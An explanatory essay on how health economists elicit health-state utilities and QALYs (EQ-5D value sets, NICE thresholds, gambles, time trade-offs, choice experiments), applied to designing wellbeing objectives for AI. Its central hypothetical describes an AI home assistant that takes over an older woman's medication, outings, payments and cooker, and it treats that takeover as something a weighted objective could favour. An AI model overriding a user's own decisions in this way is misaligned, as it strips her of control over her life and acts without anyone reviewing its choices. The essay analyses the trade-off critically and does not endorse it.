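# Health utility elicitation as a guide for AI wellbeing objectives

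## What is a health-state utility, and why would it matter to AI designers?

A health-state utility is a number for how good or bad it is to live in a particular state of health. Full health scores 1, and a state as bad as being dead scores 0. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative numbers. Health economists obtain these numbers by elicitation, which means asking people to make structured choices or ratings and inferring values from their answers. Public agencies use the results to compare treatments with different kinds of benefits, such as a cancer drug that adds months of life and a migraine drug that improves quality of life without extending it.

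The comparison depends on where the zero sits. On an ordinary satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, nobody knows how many points a year of life is worth. Fixing the zero at being dead, which economists call anchoring to death, puts length and quality of life in one currency. A year at 0.5 then counts for as much as six months in full health. The unit of that currency is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: years lived, multiplied by the utility of the state a person lives them in. For someone who passes through several states, the total is

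$$\text{QALYs} = u_1 t_1 + u_2 t_2 + \dots + u_n t_n$$

where each $u$ is the utility of a state and each $t$ is the number of years spent in it. Researchers began weighting years of life by health or function around 1970, and Zeckhauser and Shepard first used the term in print in 1976.

### From a questionnaire to a number

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) relies on QALYs when it advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. In its methods manual, NICE (2022) bases utilities on patients' descriptions of their own health and on values supplied by a representative sample of the public.

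NICE prefers to describe health states with a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care (washing and dressing), usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers in each area, and the current one offers five, from no problems to extreme problems. Five answers in five areas make 3,125 possible profiles, which researchers write as strings of digits. Profile 11111 means no problems in any area, and 21131 means slight trouble walking, moderate pain and no other problems.

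The digits are only labels, so they don't settle whether 21111 is a better state than 11112. To compare the two, researchers need a value set, the table of weights that turns a profile into a single score. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) presents the current UK one, which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults covering 102 of the profiles. The interviews used time trade-off, a task that measures how many years of life a person would give up to live the rest in full health. A statistical model then estimated values for all the profiles, including the about 97% that no respondent had judged.

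The older British value set, which Dolan published in 1997 for the three-answer version, starts at 1 for full health and subtracts for each problem. Moderate pain takes off 0.123, moderate anxiety or depression takes off 0.071, and any departure from full health takes off a further 0.081. A person with only these two problems therefore scores 1 − 0.123 − 0.071 − 0.081 = 0.725. If any answer is at the worst level, another 0.269 comes off.

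Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied the new table to the answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 national health survey. The average score was 0.891 overall, 0.812 among people aged 75 and over, and 0.243 among those who rated their own health as very bad. The lowest score the table allows is −0.567. The survey covered only private households, not care homes, so the average for the oldest group is probably higher than it would be for everyone aged 75 and over.

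### Two treatments compared

Suppose patients with some illness live four years on current care, and two new drugs become available. Drug A adds a year of life without making any of the years better. Drug B makes the four years better but doesn't extend life. All the figures here are invented.

| | Years | Utility | QALYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | £8,000 |
| Drug A | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | £23,000 |
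| Drug B | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | £32,000 |

Against current care, drug A gains 0.6 QALYs for an extra £15,000, or £25,000 per QALY. Drug B gains 0.8 for an extra £24,000, or £30,000 per QALY. If both drugs are on offer, though, the relevant comparison for B is with A, and there the health service would pay £9,000 more for 0.2 QALYs, which is £45,000 per QALY. NICE asks for this step-by-step comparison as standard. (A real appraisal would also discount future costs and health by 3.5% a year.)

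Suppose a new survey of the public puts the first state at 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the better state at 0.85 instead of 0.8. The patients, drugs and prices are unchanged. Drug A now gains 0.7 QALYs, and its cost per QALY falls to about £21,400. Drug B gains only 0.6, and its cost per QALY rises to £40,000. Drug A is now both the cheaper drug and the one that produces more health.

Something close to this happened in England in 2026. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new value set. The new set gives most states higher values and puts them closer together, so extra time alive is worth more and an improvement in health is worth less. The median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer drugs and rose by 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, without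 extending life. The sample is small, but the cost per QALY rose in all 11 decisions in the second group. According to Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, the drug industry's British trade association checked 71 appraisals and also found that the effect depended on the type of treatment.

NICE adopted the new table anyway on 27 August 2026. In its earlier consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the agency accepted that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but defended the new weights as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. Cheng and colleagues note that value sets can differ because of whom researchers asked, how they asked and how they modelled the answers, and that there is no external gold standard to check the result against. The new survey is more recent and had much stricter quality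 control than the old one, which is a good reason to prefer it, but researchers can't confirm that its weights are more accurate the way an engineer can check a thermometer against a known temperature.

The relative weights of the five areas also changed, with anxiety or depression and usual activities now counting for more and mobility and self-care for less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the health economics research organisation OHE. The commentary leaves open whether this reflects a real change in British preferences over three decades or is partly a product of the new wording and interview method.

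### What agencies do with the number

NICE committees consider more than a treatment's cost per QALY. When a treatment costs less than £25,000 per QALY, they normally go by the estimate, provided they believe it. Above that figure they must also consider how uncertain the estimate is, any benefits the QALY leaves out, and the treatment's effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000 the case for the treatment has to be stronger still. For very severe conditions, committees can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. Charlton reviewed 29 studies of how NICE reaches its decisions and found that cost-effectiveness was central but that ten other factors also mattered, including clinical need, rarity and age.

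The weights inside the QALY come from interviews with the public, but ministers set the price that the health service will pay for one. Until 2026 the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000. The government agreed to raise it as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, according to a health minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). NICE expects the higher range to let through three to five more medicines a year.

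### The assistant and the older user

The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* cites the QALY as an example of explicit utilities used in practice, in a discussion of how to design utilities and rewards so that a system behaves as its designers want. It argues that people can dispute a utility only if it is stated openly, and that if society avoids the uncomfortable conversation about what to value and by how much, AI tools will use "someone else's utilities".

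In an invented example, a woman of 82 lives alone with an AI assistant that has access to her calendar, pill dispenser, bank account and cooker controls. The assistant could advise her by reminding her about tablets, warning her about ice on the pavement and pointing out a suspicious payment, while leaving the decisions to her. Or it could take over by releasing the tablets on its own schedule, cancelling outings in bad weather, blocking payments and switching off the cooker. Assume that taking over would make her safer. It would also remove many decisions from her day. Autonomy here means control over daily life, as distinct from physical independence, which the assistant might well improve.

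The EQ-5D would measure only part of this. Fewer falls could mean less pain and better mobility. If she resented the arrangement, some of that resentment might appear under anxiety or depression. But none of the five areas covers who makes the decisions. A woman who can walk, wash, dress and go about her usual day without pain or worry scores 1, whether she or the assistant arranged it.

A designer who wanted to count the loss could add a second term. The simplest objective of this kind is a weighted sum,

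$$V = w_W W + w_A A$$

where $W$ is her wellbeing, $A$ is her autonomy, and the two weights fix how much each one counts. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. Advising gives $W = 0.70$ and $A = 0.90$; taking over gives $W = 0.80$ and $A = 0.60$. Taking over gains 0.10 of wellbeing and costs 0.30 of autonomy, so it comes out ahead when

$$0.10\,w_W > 0.30\,w_A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{w_A}{w_W} < \frac{1}{3}$$

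The ratio $w_A / w_W$ is an exchange rate, the amount of wellbeing that makes up for the loss of one unit of autonomy. At a rate of one half, the lost autonomy is worth 0.15 of wellbeing, which is more than she gains, so the assistant should stick to advice. At a rate of one quarter, the loss is worth only 0.075, which is less than she gains, so the assistant should take over.

An assistant's choices imply an exchange rate between wellbeing and autonomy even if its developers leave the weights out of the design. Suppose they instead train it on people's ratings of its behaviour, or give it a page of instructions about being caring and respectful. If the assistant takes over, its behaviour fits only rates of a third or less, and if it doesn't, only rates of a third or more. Further choices narrow the range. Suppose it does take over, and managing all her money as well would add another 0.10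 of wellbeing but remove another 0.50 of autonomy. If it declines to go that far, the rate must be at least one fifth. Someone who watched enough of these choices could estimate the rate quite closely without seeing the objective.

This inference assumes that a sum of this form describes the assistant's behaviour. An erratic assistant, which takes over on poor terms one day and declines on better terms the next, has no single rate. A rule that the assistant must never override her refusal acts like an infinite rate, and some would say that autonomy should be protected by such a rule instead of being included in the sum. The rate is also meaningless without its units. If the designer scored autonomy from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same behaviour would correspond to a rate of one three-hundredth. Health economists deal with this problem by tying their scale to full health and being dead.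 It is much less clear what should correspond to "dead" on a scale of control over daily life.

*Foundations of Computational Agents* gives spending on earthquake-proofing schools as a public example of an unstated rate. Many officials are reluctant to weigh money against children's lives and, according to the textbook, tend to undervalue the lives as a result. An unexamined rate could as easily be too high as too low, but there is some reason to expect the assistant's rate to undervalue autonomy. Falls and missed doses leave records that developers can count and train against, but there is no record of a walk she would have chosen to take.

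The textbook also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying the utilities to see whether the decision changes. Here it changes at one third. Designers who are confident that the right rate is above one half need no further precision, because the decision is the same throughout that range. Designers who can only place it between 0.2 and 0.5 need better evidence about what people would trade, which health economists know how to collect. The stakes of a wrong rate are different for AI, however, because a NICE committee discusses its ratio and can depart from it, while an assistant that simply maximises $V$ would act on its rate many times a day without anyone reviewing its decisions.

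The designer also has to decide what $W$ measures. Philosophers commonly distinguish three views of wellbeing. If it consists in feelings, the designer should track the woman's mood through the day. If it consists in satisfied preferences, the designer should find out what she would choose. If it consists in a list of goods, such as health, friendship and perhaps running one's own life, the designer needs to check which of them she has, whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

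The choice affects $A$ as well as $W$. On the preference view, her wish to decide for herself is already part of $W$, so adding $A$ risks counting it twice. On the list view, $A$ may be one of the items in $W$. Health-state utilities are closest to the preference view, but the preferences come from a sample of the public who are mostly imagining the states in question. The views can also disagree about the same case. Suppose the assistant cancels her walk and she spends the time contentedly watching television, though she would have gone out if anyone had asked her. Her mood is fine, but her preference went unmet, and on a list that includes running one's own life, she is worse off even if she never minds.

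## How do researchers turn people's choices into utilities?

Few people could say offhand whether a year with frequent headaches is worth 0.7 or 0.8 of a healthy year, so health economists rarely ask for the number. They offer a choice between living with the headaches and an alternative, such as a gamble or a shorter life, and change the terms until the respondent can't decide between the two. At this point of indifference, the respondent values both options equally, so researchers can work out the value of living with the headaches from the terms of the alternative. Newer methods estimate utilities from large numbers of simple choices instead of searching for indifference.

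Every method also relies on an assumption about how people value risk, time or the health of others. If that assumption is false, the resulting utility is wrong even if the respondent answered carefully.

### Gambles

In a standard gamble, the respondent imagines having a lasting health problem and chooses between two options. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement Among Patients* (Eckert, Fife and Carter, 2023) gives the usual terms. Without treatment, the person lives another $T$ years with the problem for certain. With treatment, they have a probability $p$ of living $T$ years in normal health and a probability $1-p$ of dying immediately. The interviewer varies $p$ until the respondent finds the two options equally good.

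Suppose this happens when the chance of a cure is 0.8. With full health at 1 and being dead at 0, the utility of living with the problem is

$$u = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$$

In general, the utility is $p$. Milder problems get higher utilities because people will accept only a small risk of death to get rid of them.

The equation assumes expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Valuing Wellbeing alongside Health with the Discrete Choice Experiment Method* (Wang, 2024) lists the conditions that a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. One is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Another is independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options must not change which one the person prefers. Continuity requires that, for any outcome between the best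 and the worst, some gamble between those two is equally good. A respondent who would accept no risk of death to cure a headache breaks this condition. People do break these conditions. A respondent who hates gambling with death may also insist on a 95% chance of a cure, and the headaches then score 0.95 however much they spoil the person's days.

### Shorter lives

Time trade-off questions don't involve a gamble. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) gives the script that interviewers read out. Life A is ten years in full health followed by death, and Life B is ten years with the health problems shown on the screen, also followed by death. The interviewer asks which life the respondent would choose, then shortens or lengthens Life A until the two seem about the same to the respondent.

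The opening question has an obvious answer, and Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, point out that this makes it a natural check on whether the respondent has understood. A common second question compares ten years in the state with immediate death, to find out whether the respondent considers the state better or worse than being dead. After that the search might go as follows. Offered five healthy years, the respondent prefers ten years with headaches. Offered eight, they prefer the healthy years. At seven they can't choose. Wiedermann and Frick (2014), in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, use this very case as their example. Seven healthy years are worth as much as ten with headaches, so

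$$10 \times u = 7 \times 1, \qquad u = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

If a respondent is indifferent at $y$ healthy years, the score is $y/10$. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* describes a protocol in which the smallest step in the search for this point is six months, or 0.05 on the utility scale.

The formula assumes what economists call constant proportional trade-off, which means that someone who would give up three years out of ten would also give up six out of twenty, or eighteen months out of five years. If people would put up with headaches for a short time but find them intolerable over decades, the utility of living with headaches depends on how long they last. The formula also values a year at the end of the period the same as a year at the start, although many people care more about the years just ahead.

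### States worse than dead

Some respondents would rather die immediately than live for ten years in a very bad state. Standard time trade-off can't score such a state, because the interviewer can't make Life A shorter than zero years.

In a standard gamble the solution is to swap two of the outcomes. Now immediate death is the certain option, and the gamble offers either full health, with probability $p$, or the dreaded state. At indifference the gamble is worth 0, the value of being dead:

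$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\,u = 0, \qquad u = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A respondent who needs an 80% chance of full health before taking the gamble gives the state a utility of −0.8/0.2 = −4. By the same formula, one who needs a 99% chance gives it −99.

The early form of time trade-off had a similar problem. For the 1997 British value set, people compared immediate death with a ten-year life that combined some years in the state and some in full health. If $x$ healthy years are just enough to make the whole life as good as dying now, then $x + (10-x)u = 0$, and $u = -x/(10-x)$. The survey worked in steps of three months, so the lowest possible score was −9.75/0.25 = −39, from a respondent who needed nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in the state.

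One such answer can distort an average. If nine people give a state 0.3 and the tenth gives it −39, the mean is −3.63, although nine of the ten think the state is better than being dead. Researchers dealt with this by rescaling negative scores to between 0 and −1, for example by replacing −39 with −0.975. The mean is then 0.17, which seems more sensible. But a rescaled score is no longer the value that the respondent's choice implied, and *Health and happiness research topics*, an overview of ways to improve health metrics, notes that analysts acknowledged that the change had no theoretical basis.

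Composite time trade-off, the method behind the current UK value set, avoids the rescaling. Every question starts in the ordinary way, with ten years in the state against up to ten healthy years. If the respondent gives up all the healthy years, the interviewer adds ten more to both lives. Life B is now ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state, and Life A is a period of up to ten years in full health. The extra years, known as lead time, give the respondent something further to trade. At indifference

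$$y \times 1 = 10 \times 1 + 10 \times u, \qquad u = \frac{y}{10} - 1$$

In an example from *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), the respondent finds five healthy years as good as Life B, so the state scores 5/10 − 1 = −0.5. This person would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad years at the end of Life B.

The lowest possible score is −1, which goes to respondents who give up all the lead time because they consider dying today at least as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. The interview stops there, so a person who would have needed thirty healthy years to accept the ten in the state gets the same −1 as a person who needed exactly ten. The lowest possible score depends only on the durations the researchers choose. With $L$ years of lead time and $D$ years in the state, it is $-L/D$, so 50 years of lead time before the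 same ten years in the state would lower it to −5. *Health and happiness research topics* cites a study in which the lowest value fell from about −1.5 to about −4 when the lead time went from twice to five times as long as the time in the state.

The method also has its own assumption, which Janssen and colleagues call additive independence, meaning that ten years in the state are equally bad whether or not ten healthy years come first. This assumption fails for someone who would find the state easier to bear after a good decade, or harder because of the contrast.

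When Janssen and colleagues tried the method on 121 people in Rotterdam, the worst state in the set averaged −0.104. But people disagreed a good deal, and their answers for severe states bunched at 0 and at −1. To turn such answers into a value set, Rowen and colleagues used a Tobit model, a type of regression designed for measurements that are cut off at a limit.

The share of health states scored below zero varies a lot between value sets. It is about a third in the 1997 British set, but only 5.1% in the set that Devlin and colleagues produced for England. The two studies used different questionnaires, interviews and statistical models, so the scoring of bad states may explain only part of the gap. NICE never adopted the English set. Cheng and colleagues report that an independent review raised concerns about some of the interviews and the modelling, though its findings remain disputed.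 Disability advocates object to negative scores on ethical grounds, whatever method produces them.

### Ratings and numbers of people

A visual analogue scale is much quicker. The respondent marks a point on a line, often drawn like a thermometer, that runs from 0 for the worst health they can imagine to 100 for the best. If they also mark where being dead would go, researchers can convert the ratings to utilities:

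$$u = \frac{\text{rating of the state} - \text{rating of dead}}{100 - \text{rating of dead}}$$

If a person rates a state at 90 and dead at 20, the state's utility is (90 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.875. The same formula gives negative utilities to states rated worse than dead, such as −0.125 for a state rated at 10.

The calculation assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in value, so that moving from 20 to 30 is as large an improvement as moving from 80 to 90. There is little reason to think respondents use the line this way, since nobody has asked them to give anything up. A person who rates blindness at 50, on a line where dead is 0 and full health is 100, has not agreed that ten years of blindness are worth only five years of sight, and might strongly object to that trade. Wiedermann and Frick conclude that researchers should use these ratings only to rank states.

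In a person trade-off, the respondent makes a decision about other people. Two health programmes cost the same, and there is money for only one. Suppose the first would give 100 people who are about to die another year in full health, and the second would cure people of a chronic illness for a year. The interviewer varies the number of people in the second programme until the respondent finds the two equally worth funding. If that number is 400, then

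$$400 \times (1-u) = 100 \times 1, \qquad u = 1 - \frac{100}{400} = 0.75$$

Both programmes can cure illnesses rather than save lives. If a respondent judges curing 100 people of a state worth 0.4 to be as good as curing 300 people of another state worth $u$, then 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 300 × (1 − $u$), so $u$ is 0.8.

This assumes that respondents add up health gains, whoever receives them, which many people don't do. Someone who thinks that saving lives always comes first will demand a very large number of cures, which pushes the utility of the illness towards 1 even if they think the illness is dreadful. Wiedermann and Frick note that people also tend to refuse the task because they don't want to discriminate between patients.

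### Choices between two lives

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose which of two lives is better. A single answer shows which life a respondent prefers but not by how much, so researchers estimate the strength of preference from the pattern across many answers. If 95% of people choose A over B, the researchers infer a wide gap in value, and if 52% do, they infer a narrow one.

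The theory behind this inference is random utility. It splits the value of an option into a systematic part, $v$, and a random part, $\varepsilon$:

$$U_A = v_A + \varepsilon_A$$

Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 used it to describe how people judge which of two things is greater. For Thurstone the random part was variation in perception. Economists usually take it to be everything that affects the choice and that the researcher can't see. Either way, A wins when its total exceeds B's, which becomes more likely as the gap between $v_A$ and $v_B$ grows. Thurstone assumed that the random parts follow a bell curve. A slightly different distribution gives a much simpler formula, known as the logit:

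$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

If the two values are equal, people choose A half the time. They choose it 73% of the time when its value is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. A researcher who observes that people choose A in a share $P$ of choices can calculate the gap between the values as $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

The step from valuing whole options to valuing their features came from transport economics. In the mid-1960s Daniel McFadden studied how officials chose freeway routes. He treated the value of each route as depending on features such as its length, its construction cost and the parkland it would take up, and used past decisions to estimate how much each feature had counted. Health economists do the same with pain, mobility and the other parts of a health state.

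Here is a small example with invented figures. Let a year in full health add $\beta$ to the value of a life, and let moderate pain take away $\lambda$ for each year it lasts. Ten years in pain are then worth $10(\beta-\lambda)$, and seven healthy years $7\beta$. A survey finds that 62% of people choose ten years in pain over seven healthy years, and that 82% choose them over five healthy years. By the logit formula these shares correspond to gaps of about 0.5 and 1.5, so

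$$10(\beta-\lambda) - 7\beta = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 10(\beta-\lambda) - 5\beta = 1.5$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2\beta = 1$, so $\beta = 0.5$. Putting this back into either equation gives $\lambda = 0.1$. Pain therefore removes a fifth of the value of a year, and the utility of living with it is

$$u = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.8$$

The result implies that half of people would choose ten years in pain and half would choose eight healthy years. Survey respondents did not have to find that point themselves, and no option was immediate death. If $\lambda$ had been larger than $\beta$, the utility would have been negative, and no separate procedure would have been needed.

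Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, used this design for the five-answer EQ-5D. They showed 1,799 people in the UK pairs of lives lasting one, five or ten years, and each person made 15 choices online. The researchers selected 120 pairs out of tens of millions of possible ones. The model has 20 weights for health problems, four in each of the five areas, and one for length of life. With so many unknowns and noisy answers, no set of weights fits every percentage exactly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the observed choices most probable:

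$$\text{maximise } \sum \ln P(\text{the option that the respondent chose})$$

Many choice experiments leave out the length of life. Devlin and colleagues, for instance, showed each respondent seven pairs of health states and asked only which state in each pair was better. The logit depends only on differences in value, so adding 100 to the value of every state would leave its predictions unchanged. Such data can show that one state is much better than another, but not whether either is better than being dead. Devlin and colleagues fixed the scale by combining the choices with time trade-off answers from the same interviews. Other researchers offer "dead" as one of the options. Wang compared this method with choices that include length of life in a survey of 4,056 people in the UK and Australia. The "dead" option put a larger share of states below zero in both countries, so the scale depends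 on how researchers anchor it.

The random part of the theory causes a subtler difficulty, because the logit infers a huge gap in value from a near-unanimous choice. Nearly everyone would rather have no trouble walking than slight trouble walking, so choice experiments may exaggerate how bad mild problems are, as *Health and happiness research topics* mentions. Disagreement can have the opposite effect and make strong preferences look weak. The 62% in the example could mean that everybody was a little unsure, or that 62% firmly preferred one life and 38% firmly preferred the other. The basic model treats these cases alike because it assumes a single set of weights for everyone.

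Careless answers do less harm than one might expect. If respondents choose more erratically, all the weights shrink together. Halving both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ in the example would still give a utility of 0.8, because only their ratio matters. (This holds if everyone is equally erratic. If some people are much more consistent than others, the simple model gives biased weights.)

When a question has three or more options, the logit also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose people are evenly split between an AI assistant that gives advice and one that takes over. If researchers add a second assistant that takes over and differs from the first only in its voice, the logit predicts that each of the three will get a third of the choices. More plausibly, the advising assistant would keep its half and the other two would share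 the rest.

AI developers commonly use the same family of models. To train a chatbot on human preferences, they show people two answers to a request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

fits the comparisons as well as possible. The chatbot's further training rewards it for high-scoring answers. Since only differences matter here too, the scores have no natural zero: a reward of 5 doesn't mean that an answer did its reader any good, only that people would probably prefer it to one with a reward of 3. The reward model also lacks the short list of named weights that a health economist gets. If it has learned to value an assistant that leaves decisions to the user, that preference is spread over millions or billions of parameters, and developers have to infer it from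 the scores.

### The best and worst thing about a life

The form of best-worst scaling that health economists mostly use shows the respondent one life at a time. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) used it to value five things that a person may be able to have: stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, from none to full. A respondent might see a life with full autonomy and achievement, moderate stability, and little attachment or enjoyment, and would then pick the best and worst things about it.

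The statistical model is again a logit, but the options are now the features of one life. The more often people pick a feature as best, the higher its value. The model treats a choice of worst as a choice of best with the signs of all the values reversed. Suppose a life has three features worth 1, 0 and −1. The model predicts that 67% of people will pick the first as best, 24% the second and 9% the third. It predicts that 9% will pick the first as worst, 24% the second and 67% the third. In the survey by Flynn and colleagues, 413 people picked the best and worst features of up to 16 lives each, and the researchers estimated a value for all 20 levels.

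The results show that steps between answers can differ greatly in value even when they look equal. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* reports scores for a related questionnaire designed for people aged 65 and over. Going from no love and friendship to a little adds 0.147 to a person's score, while going from a lot to all that they want adds only 0.021.

Neither questionnaire uses being dead as its zero. Flynn and colleagues set 0 at having none of the five capabilities and 1 at having all of them in full. They reasoned that although a dead person has no capabilities, a living person with none isn't necessarily as badly off as a dead one. A scale of control over daily life could likewise have no point for "dead", provided that nobody uses it to trade control against years of life. Scores from a scale without that point can't be used to calculate QALYs.

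### Asking about control over daily life

A designer could reword each of these tasks for the 82-year-old woman and her AI assistant. Autonomy in these questions means control over daily life.

| Task | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What risk of immediate death would you accept to make your own decisions again? |
| Time trade-off | How many of your next ten years would you give up to make your own decisions in the rest? |
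| Visual analogue scale | How good, from 0 to 100, is a life in which an assistant runs your day? |
| Person trade-off | How many people must avoid a fall to justify taking over the decisions of 100 others? |
| Discrete choice experiment | Would you rather decide for yourself and have more pain, or let the assistant decide and have less? |
| Best-worst scaling | Your assistant runs your day, you have no pain and you see friends weekly. What is the best thing about this life, and what is the worst? |

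The first two questions require people to weigh death against an assistant that cancels their outings. *Health and happiness research topics* notes that many respondents won't give up any time to avoid a mild illness, and people may often respond the same way to loss of control. A woman could resent the assistant every day and still not want to die six months sooner to be rid of it. Time trade-off would then give her life a score of 1, as if she didn't mind the assistant.

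Time trade-off makes more sense for severe losses, and researchers have already used it for burdens other than illness. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, Stainer, Morgan and colleagues (2026) asked members of the British public to imagine caring for a relative with a rare disease that makes the skin blister and tear. They defined the best state as full health with no caring duties, so respondents could give up years of life to escape the duties themselves. Caring for someone with a milder form of the disease scored 0.85, and with the most severe form, 0.64. A study of people in institutions that control nearly every hour of their day could likewise define the best state as full health plus the freedom to run one's own life.

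Respondents also find it hard to identify the point of indifference. In the Rotterdam trial, 98% said the instructions were clear, but 60% found it difficult to decide when the two lives were equally good. They had a trained interviewer beside them and spent a median of 68 seconds on each state. In an earlier online study, which had no interviewers and used a different version of the task, the median was 17 seconds and many people evidently rushed.

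Person trade-off is well suited to a company choosing a default setting for a million users, because the company is deciding for other people and has to accept more falls among some of them or less control for others. But the answers would reflect both how much control matters to a person and what respondents consider fair, and a designer who needs the first would have trouble separating it from the second.

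A discrete choice experiment looks like the best fit for estimating the exchange rate between wellbeing and autonomy. The rate is a ratio of weights, which the logit estimates most directly, and respondents can reveal it without thinking about death. Suppose, again with invented figures, that having an assistant make the day's decisions lowers the value of a life by 0.6 on the logit scale and moderate pain lowers it by 1.2. Loss of control then counts half as much as moderate pain. If a health value set deducts 0.10 for moderate pain, the designer can put the loss of control at about 0.05, assuming that the people in both surveys feel much the same about pain. The assistant's decision changes at a rate of one third, so the designer should also include pairs of lives where people with rates above one third would choose differently from people with rates below it.

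Some evidence suggests that this can work. Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, surveyed 2,463 people in the UK and Australia about lives described by 13 features, including control. Most respondents said they understood the questions, and more severe problems mostly received larger weights, as expected. But only a little over a quarter said they had considered all the information every time, and 18% had focused on how long each life lasted. The weights for wellbeing features were also more often too uncertain to distinguish from zero than the weights for health. A survey about an assistant would work better with four or five features than with 13.

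Best-worst scaling is even easier, and it helps researchers find out which aspects of control people care about most. It is weaker evidence for an exchange rate, because a respondent who calls loss of control the worst thing about a life hasn't said what they would give up to get it back. Existing autonomy scores also measure independence, which an assistant could increase while leaving a person fewer decisions of their own.

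Some respondents will always choose the life in which they decide for themselves, however much pain the survey attaches to it. No finite weight on control fits their answers exactly, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether these people would give up control to avoid pain worse than any in the survey, or whether they don't regard control as something to trade.

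## Why do the methods give different numbers?

In 2013, 101 members of the British public met interviewers in London and valued three descriptions of life with osteoarthritis of the hip, each by several methods. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, reported these averages for lives of ten years:

| Osteoarthritis | Rating (out of 1) | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
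|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Moderate | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The methods rank the states in the same order but put different distances between them. Suppose a £30,000 operation turns moderate arthritis into mild arthritis for ten years. The operation gains 2.5 QALYs if we use the ratings, which works out at £12,000 per QALY. If we use the gamble, it gains only 0.9, and the cost rises to about £33,000 per QALY. A NICE committee would want further reasons to fund it at that cost.

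NICE accepts only values that come from choices, so it would not use the ratings. But choice-based methods also give different values from each other, and the gap can be much larger than in this table. *Innovations In Measuring And Valuing Outcomes* (Mukuria, 2025) compares three ways of valuing a new nine-part questionnaire on health and wellbeing, each used with a different group of people in the UK. Interviews that combined time trade-off with discrete choices gave the worst possible state a value of −0.384. The value was −0.51 in an online choice task that included a search for the position of "dead", and −0.15 in an online task in which people set the weights themselves. Pain, activity, mobility and sadness or depression mattered most in all three studies. Some of the difference may come from who took part, especially as the rules for the online choice task excluded 44% of its respondents.

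### Why gambles give higher scores

Standard gambles typically give higher utilities than time trade-offs. In the earlier examples, a respondent who accepted an 80% chance of a cure gave life with headaches a utility of 0.8, and one who found seven healthy years as good as ten with headaches gave it 0.7. If the same person gave both answers, at least one of the methods' assumptions must be false, because each formula is correct when its assumptions hold.

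One suspect is the assumption that every year of life is worth the same. Many people would rather have ten more years for certain than an even chance of twenty years or immediate death, although both options average ten years. Expected utility theory explains this risk aversion by giving later years less value than earlier ones. If $t$ years in full health are worth $t^{0.8}$ instead of $t$, the time trade-off answer means that

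$$10^{0.8} \times u = 7^{0.8}, \qquad u = 0.7^{0.8} \approx 0.75$$

The three years this person gave up were the last three, which mattered least to them, so the usual formula made the headaches look worse than they are. The gamble still gives 0.8, because the cure and the headaches both last ten years and the value of ten years cancels out. On this account, 0.8 is the right number and the time trade-off result is too low.

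Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, casts doubt on the gamble as well. It describes how people actually choose, including when they break the rules of expected utility. According to the theory, people judge options as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. This is loss aversion. Suppose our respondent takes ten years with headaches as the reference point. The gamble then offers a gain of $1-u$ if it succeeds and a loss of $u$ if it kills them. If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, indifference means that

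$$p\,(1-u) = \lambda\,(1-p)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{p}{p+\lambda(1-p)}$$

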